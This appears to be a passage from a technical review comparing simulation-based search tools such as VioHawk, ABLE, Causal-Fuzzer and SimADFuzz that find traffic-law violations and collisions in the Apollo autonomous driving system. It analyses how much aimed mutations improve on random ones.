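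VioHawk's lead over ABLE is unlikely to be luck. VioHawk reproduced all 13 violations that ABLE reproduced, and 27 more. Even if all violations of one law count as a single test, VioHawk broke seven laws that ABLE never broke, and ABLE broke none that VioHawk missed. If the tools were equally good, the chance of all seven differences favouring VioHawk would be 1 in 128. Repeating the experiment would confirm that VioHawk is better in this setup, but would not show why.

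### An old driving system in an old simulator

Baidu has replaced Apollo 7.0 with Apollo 8.0 and later versions, and LG stopped developing LGSVL, the simulator in both experiments, at the start of 2022. Liu and colleagues still used Apollo 7.0 and LGSVL in 2026, probably so that their results could be compared with VioHawk's.

An old driving system is still a fair target for comparing search tools, because every tool is tested against the same faults. The faults may also persist in newer versions. Li and colleagues retested the nine new violations on Apollo 8.0, and eight still occurred. A patch had removed the ninth, overtaking across a solid yellow line.

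The age of the tested driving system matters more for predictions based on these results. Li and colleagues observed that Apollo accounts for only some basic traffic rules, such as traffic lights, and that its code for other laws is missing or scattered. A system that complied better with traffic law would commit these violations less often, even in situations that could trigger them. VioHawk's median of ten runs might then rise considerably.

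### An oracle is not a score

Li and colleagues gave every rival tool VioHawk's oracles, so all the tools counted the same events as violations. They say this makes the comparison fair. But a tool that scores scenarios on collisions will still search for collisions, even with an oracle for illegal parking, and will detect illegal parking only if it happens to occur.

AutoFuzz seems to have been in this position. Zhong and colleagues' collision scores include the ego vehicle's speed at impact and its distance to other objects. Their scores for leaving the road or lane include the distance to the opposite lane and to areas where cars can't drive. None of these values shows whether the ego vehicle is about to park too close to a stop sign.

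AutoFuzz is also the only rival that calculates a direction for its mutations, using the gradient of its neural network. Li and colleagues nevertheless group it with the tools that lack deterministic guidance. That grouping is defensible because the direction is learned, but having a direction is not enough. The network learns from past runs to separate scenarios with a violation from those without. If no run has yet broken the parking law, every example has the same label, and the gradient contains no information about parking. AutoFuzz's three successes came after 11, 16 and 24 runs, probably before its network had learned much.

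Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that AutoFuzz, SAMOTA, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz can hardly steer towards the target violations because they have no way to formalise complex laws. The four tools' failures on parking, pedestrians and overtaking are weak evidence about guidance because the tools also lacked a suitable score.

It is less clear what LawBreaker and ABLE were optimising for. Their language can express many traffic laws, but someone has to write each law in it. Li and colleagues say that both tools originally supported the two traffic-light laws. Seven of the other eight are US laws taken from AVChecker's results, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they wrote formulas for these seven or only attached the oracles. If they only attached the oracles, LawBreaker and ABLE spent three hours at a time optimising for something else. That would explain why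 ABLE did so well on traffic lights and so badly on parking.

Some signs suggest that the tools did have suitable scores. The overtaking law came from LawBreaker's published violations, so LawBreaker should have had a formula for it, yet it failed in all four searches. ABLE broke the US law about a vehicle stopped behind a crosswalk in both experiments. Liu and colleagues explain both tools' failures by saying that the laws' full meaning is hard to capture in formal languages, which would make little sense if nobody had tried to write the laws in such a language. However, SAMOTA also broke the crosswalk law once, without a score designed for it, so ABLE may have done so by chance.

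Zhang and colleagues designed ABLE to target many laws at once. Targeting a single named law should make its task easier, but only if Li and colleagues removed the other laws from its reward, and they don't mention doing so.

### The comparison that is missing

Neither group tested VioHawk's score with random mutation. VioHawk differs from ABLE and LawBreaker in its score, its seed selection, its operators and where it applies them. Only the last is deterministic guidance. Running VioHawk with one of the five zones picked at random, and everything else unchanged, would show how much the guidance contributes.

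VioHawk's success is probably due more to its mutations than to its ranking of scenarios. According to the published run counts, it found eight of its 40 violations within five runs. With so few scenarios in the store, a better method for choosing seeds can hardly have made much difference. For the parking laws, VioHawk's formula treats the area near a crosswalk as hazardous only while the ego vehicle is standing still, so the score is zero for most of a normal drive. VioHawk still reproduced 15 of the 16 parking violations, ten of them within ten runs.

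But those mutations combine a useful set of operators with a rule for aiming them. VioHawk adds vehicles that drive steadily along their lanes close to the ego vehicle, and these might often cause a violation even without careful aim. Suppose only one of the five zones is useful at each step and the score preserves all progress. Choosing zones at random would then take about five times as many runs, so a violation that took VioHawk ten runs would take 50. Those 50 runs would fit well within the three-hour limit, and the random version would reproduce most of the 42 violations.

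Random attempts would succeed far less often if the score did not rise until several vehicles were in place. If two vehicles each had to land in one particular zone, only one random attempt in 25 would get both right. With three vehicles, it would be one in 125, and many three-hour searches would fail. The value of guidance therefore depends on how many correct changes a violation requires before the score improves, which neither group measured. Running the random version on all 42 violations would take at most 126 hours on one simulator.

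## What happens when direction is added to a search, and what it costs

Neither group ran VioHawk with randomly chosen zones, but similar published experiments on several other tools replaced aimed mutations with random ones. Most of these tools look for collisions, not for violations of one named law. They also differ in how much they direct the search, since some rules pick only the vehicle to change, while others also determine how it should move.

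### Picking the vehicle

Causal-Fuzzer, the tool by Tang and colleagues, estimates which scripted vehicles influence the ego vehicle most and mutates those more often. It divides the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 cells. At each moment of a run, it records which cells contain a vehicle, whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning or driving steadily, and whether a collision occurs. It then fits a model in which each of these quantities is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise:

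*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the effect of *x*ⱼ on *x*ᵢ, and *e*ᵢ is the noise. A cell's influence is the sum of all its effects. A vehicle's influence is the average influence of the cells it occupied over the run. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an oncoming car has an influence of 0.04 and a car in the next lane has an influence of 0.73. Causal-Fuzzer would therefore change the second car with a probability of 0.73/0.77, or 95%.

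Unlike AutoFuzz's neural network, the estimate can be useful before any violation has occurred, because the ego vehicle's braking and steering show which vehicles it responds to. But the estimate is crude. It assumes that effects add linearly, although Tang and colleagues describe the real relationships as often non-linear, and it doesn't determine whether the chosen vehicle should go faster or slower.

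In ten-hour searches on Apollo 7.0, Causal-Fuzzer found 98.4 violations on average. The best rival, DoppelTest, which lets copies of the driving system control several vehicles at once, found 42.4. Causal-Fuzzer found 52.6 when all its mutations were random, so most of its lead depended on aiming them, even though the full version aimed only half. Without the tool's other new part, which favours runs with new patterns of cause and effect, it found 71.8. The two losses add up to more than the whole lead over DoppelTest, so the parts seem to reinforce each other, and the lead can't be divided exactly between them.

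Causal-Fuzzer found its first violation after 32.1 scenarios, against 71.5 for DoppelTest, but this is much weaker evidence that direction helps. Tang and colleagues didn't measure the time to first violation for the version with random mutation. Nearly 90% of the gap comes from one of the four test situations, a straight two-way road, where Causal-Fuzzer needed 7.5 scenarios and DoppelTest 147. When the ego vehicle had to change lanes on a one-way road, Causal-Fuzzer needed 69 scenarios and random testing only 31. Tang and colleagues explain that every vehicle on that road affects the ego vehicle, so the estimated influences hardly differed at first. Each of these figures is an average of two searches.

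*SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) uses a simpler rule based on distance. After each run, it removes scripted vehicles that moved less than 10 metres in total or kept moving away from the ego vehicle. It replaces them with new vehicles on random routes and changes the routes of the rest. The rule identifies vehicles that contribute little, but it doesn't determine where the new ones should go.

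In ten-hour searches on two end-to-end driving systems, SimADFuzz found 166 distinct violations, compared with 93 for the best competing tool. SimADFuzz also uses trained models to select its seeds, so its mutations may not account for the whole lead. In a separate three-hour test, the full tool found 28 violations, while a version with random selection and mutation found 10.

A third version kept the trained selection but mutated at random. It caused one collision and brought 8 scripted vehicles within 50 metres of the ego vehicle, while the full tool caused three collisions and brought 15 vehicles that close. These counts are small and apparently come from one search each. The random version also completed only 37 scenarios, compared with 48 for the full tool, because it often gave the ego vehicle longer drives. Per scenario, the full tool brought about 45% more vehicles within 50 metres,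 half the increase in the totals.

### Picking the change as well

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, present a tool that also determines whether a vehicle should speed up or slow down. It looks for places that both the ego vehicle and a scripted vehicle pass through. If they arrive within three seconds of each other, the tool counts a conflict. Conflicts are much more common than collisions, and the search aims for them first:

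1. In the first stage, the tool looks for arrivals that are between 3 and 15 seconds apart. If the ego vehicle arrives first, the tool makes the scripted vehicle 1 m/s faster up to that point, and if the scripted vehicle arrives first, 1 m/s slower. The score is the number of conflicts in the scenario.
2. After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which tries to turn conflicts into collisions. It makes sharper changes just before the meeting point, such as cutting a vehicle's speed by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second. The score now rises as the arrival times get closer.

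Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a crossing after 10 seconds, and a scripted vehicle 140 metres away approaches it at 10 m/s. The scripted vehicle arrives after 14 seconds, four seconds behind the ego vehicle, which is too late for a conflict. At 11 m/s it arrives after 12.7 seconds, which is close enough for a conflict.

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo 7.0, on a straight road with two scripted vehicles. They compared it with AV-Fuzzer and with MOSAT, a genetic algorithm that mutates scenarios by inserting ready-made sequences of manoeuvres. Each search had 1,600 runs.

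| Search | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 310 | 11 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random mutations | 123 | 4 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |

The effect of direction is clearest when comparing the two versions that have only the second stage. The one with aimed mutations produced 60% more collisions than the other, and three more types. The first stage added even more, but it introduces both an intermediate goal and further aimed mutations, so their effects can't be separated.

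The full tool and AV-Fuzzer both caused about 300 collisions, so the full tool's advantage is almost entirely in the variety of collisions. AV-Fuzzer, which mutates at random, caused about 50% more collisions than the directed version without the first stage. A good search without direction can therefore cause more collisions than a weaker search with it. The number of collision types is less certain, because Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions by eye.

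### Following a learned gradient

*From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a learned model to direct its search. The model predicts how dangerous a road user will be from its starting position relative to the ego vehicle. It learns from near misses as well as collisions, using distance, heading and closing speed. The model's gradient gives the direction in which to move each starting position.

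Following the gradient alone could send every road user to the same dangerous spot. The tool therefore uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a group of points, or particles, uphill while keeping them apart. Here each particle *x*ᵢ is the starting position and heading of one road user, and the tool moves it in the direction

φ(*x*ᵢ) = (1/*N*) Σⱼ [ *k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) · τ ∇*h*(*x*ⱼ) + β ∇*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) ]

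- *h* is the predicted danger, so the first term pulls the particle towards more dangerous positions.
- *k* is the similarity of two particles, which is highest when they coincide. The gradient in the second term is taken with respect to *x*ⱼ, so this term pushes neighbouring particles apart.
- τ and β set the strength of the pull and the push, and *N* is the number of particles, normally five.

The tool starts each search step from a random scenario that differs as much as possible from all earlier ones, then applies SVGD. During the run, a method based on KING, an older gradient-based tool, keeps steering the road users towards danger. Liang and colleagues ran 400 scenarios with 20 road users on each of four maps, and repeated this four times. The table shows averages over the four maps for Apollo 8.0.

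| How the tool chooses starting positions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Diverse starts, then SVGD (full tool) | 22.8% |
| Random starts, then SVGD | 19.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.2% |
| Random starts only (KING) | 19.9% |

SVGD didn't raise the violation rate when the starts were random. The full tool did better than the other three versions, so the gain came either from the diverse starts or from their combination with SVGD. Testing diverse starts without SVGD would show which, but Liang and colleagues didn't do this. The version with a genetic algorithm doesn't separate the two explanations because it replaces both parts at once.

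SVGD probably achieved so little by itself for two reasons. The particles are road users within one scenario, so pushing them apart spreads traffic around the ego vehicle but doesn't make scenarios differ from each other. Every version also steered the road users during the run, so better starting positions could improve the results less.

Liang and colleagues report an improvement in the violation rate of "up to 27.68%". This is the relative gain over one competing method on one map, where the rates were 23.06% and 18.06%, a difference of five percentage points.

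### Small gains on common failures

Replacing random mutations with aimed ones raised the count by 60% in the conflict search and by 87% in Causal-Fuzzer. Gains of this size are far too small to explain VioHawk's lead over ABLE on the pedestrian and parking laws, where ABLE never succeeded.

However, the failures in these experiments were common. Even with random mutations and no first stage, the conflict search caused a collision about once in 13 runs. Direction may matter more for violations that need several vehicles in the right places at once. VioHawk's rule is also more specific than those of the other tools, which mostly bring road users closer to the ego vehicle. None of these experiments measured the time needed to find a specific rare violation with and without direction, so they can't show whether the benefit grows as much as VioHawk's results would require.

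### Writing the rules

The more specific a rule is, the more work it takes to write. Someone has to describe each law by hand for VioHawk, and it can't handle laws about turn signals, because the ego vehicle can be in a legal place and still break the law by failing to signal.

A tester can get around some of these gaps by trying to trigger the manoeuvre instead of the violation. Blocking the lane ahead gives the ego vehicle a reason to change lanes, and a separate oracle can then check whether it signalled. This would probably work for turn signals, but it wouldn't help with a law that depends on something the tool's operators can't change.

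General rules take less work. Chen and colleagues need only a few speed changes to cover all their collisions, although they think separate rules for head-on, merging and crossing conflicts would find more types. Causal-Fuzzer learns from each run which vehicles matter, so nobody has to specify them for each situation. But its 32 cells record only vehicles, so it could not learn that a violation depends on a pedestrian or a red light unless someone added these to its data.

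Language models can also do part of the work, as in SLaFE, but someone still has to check their interpretation of each law and write the operators that move the traffic.

A language model can also prepare the scenarios where a search starts, as in Legend, which uses one to turn accident reports into starting scenarios. When Chen and colleagues compared Legend with their own tool on a larger map, Legend caused its first collision after 11 runs on average, and their tool after 20. But over 1,600 runs, Legend caused 110 collisions and their tool 178. Starting from a real accident seems to save time at first, but to matter less later than how the search continues. Chen and colleagues note that Legend might do better with more varied accident reports.

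### Settling on one way of failing

A search that always makes the most promising change may keep finding the same failure. In Chen and colleagues' test, MOSAT's ready-made manoeuvres caused the first collision after 7 runs, compared with 12 for their own tool. But MOSAT stopped finding new types of failure sooner than their tool did, which they attribute to its limited set of manoeuvres.

A search without direction can also be greedy. AV-Fuzzer mutates at random, but its score is based on distance, so it keeps selecting the scenarios in which vehicles come closest. Over one stretch of 100 runs, most of its collisions were of the same type. In the conflict search, aimed mutations increased the number of types from four to seven. One scenario led to three new types because a scripted vehicle conflicted with the ego vehicle at several places, and the tool worked on each.

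These counts include only failures that the oracle checks for, and most are failures that close traffic can cause. SimADFuzz and the tools compared with it found no speeding or red-light violations in their ten-hour searches. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cautious settings, such as a speed limit of 5 m/s in one driving system and direct access to the traffic lights in the other. There is also no reason to expect a rule that brings vehicles closer together to produce speeding.

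The usual remedy is to mix targeted and random changes. Half of Causal-Fuzzer's mutations are random. The second stage of the conflict search works on the most dangerous conflict half the time and on a randomly chosen one otherwise. The search also restarts from random scenarios when recent ones have become too similar.

Making a few of a search's runs random can expose faults that aimed runs miss, with little loss elsewhere. Suppose a search has 200 runs. An aimed run exposes fault A one time in ten but never exposes fault B, while a random run exposes each of them one time in 100.

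| Runs | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 aimed | almost 100% | 0% |
| 100 aimed, 100 random | almost 100% | 63% |
| 200 random | 87% | 87% |

Replacing half of the aimed runs with random ones barely affects the search for A and makes B likely to turn up. But if a random run exposes B only once in 1,000 tries, the 100 random runs have less than a 10% chance of finding it. Mixing therefore helps find common faults that the rule overlooks, but does little for rare ones. Neither group tested different shares of random changes, so the only evidence for their choice of one half is that the tools worked.

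SVGD's repulsion between particles is another remedy, but its effect depends on the settings. Liang and colleagues found that when τ was 5 instead of the usual 1, the particles collapsed into one place and the road users piled up unrealistically.

### When the car has no lawful way out

A rule that surrounds the ego vehicle with traffic may leave it no legal choice. In one case that Liang and colleagues found in Apollo, a vehicle accelerated and merged into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle steered slightly to the right to avoid a collision and crossed a solid line. The oracle recorded a violation, but many human drivers would have done the same. In another of their cases, crashed vehicles blocked the road ahead, and the ego vehicle stayed behind them although the lane to its right was free. That is easier to call a fault, since the driving system could have used the free lane.

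Such doubtful cases may also inflate the measured benefit of direction. If aimed mutations mainly produce more reckless traffic, the number of collisions rises faster than the number of faults found. Tang and colleagues illustrate their method with a collision that they blame on a scripted vehicle, so their 98.4 violations may include some that were not the ego vehicle's fault. Two of the three collisions that SimADFuzz caused in its three-hour test resulted from scripted vehicles changing lanes.

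Testers can prevent some of these cases. The conflict search doesn't mutate a scripted vehicle that is behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, because the vehicle behind would probably be to blame for a rear-end collision. This saves runs but makes the tool less likely to find cases where the ego vehicle brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it.

Testers can also check afterwards whether a legal option existed. VioHawk, for example, could flag runs in which no safe road was left. The check would have to look at the moment when the driving system could first have reacted, because a violation is often impossible to avoid just before it happens, even if the system caused this by driving too fast. Some unavoidable violations would still go unflagged, because VioHawk can overestimate the drivable area.

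A more direct test is to run the same scenario with a different driving system. If that system completes the scenario without breaking the law, the violation was avoidable, at least for a car that drives differently from the start. If it fails too, the scenario may be impossible, or both systems may have the same fault. Someone then has to look for the cause in the code, as Li and colleagues did for the new violations that VioHawk found.
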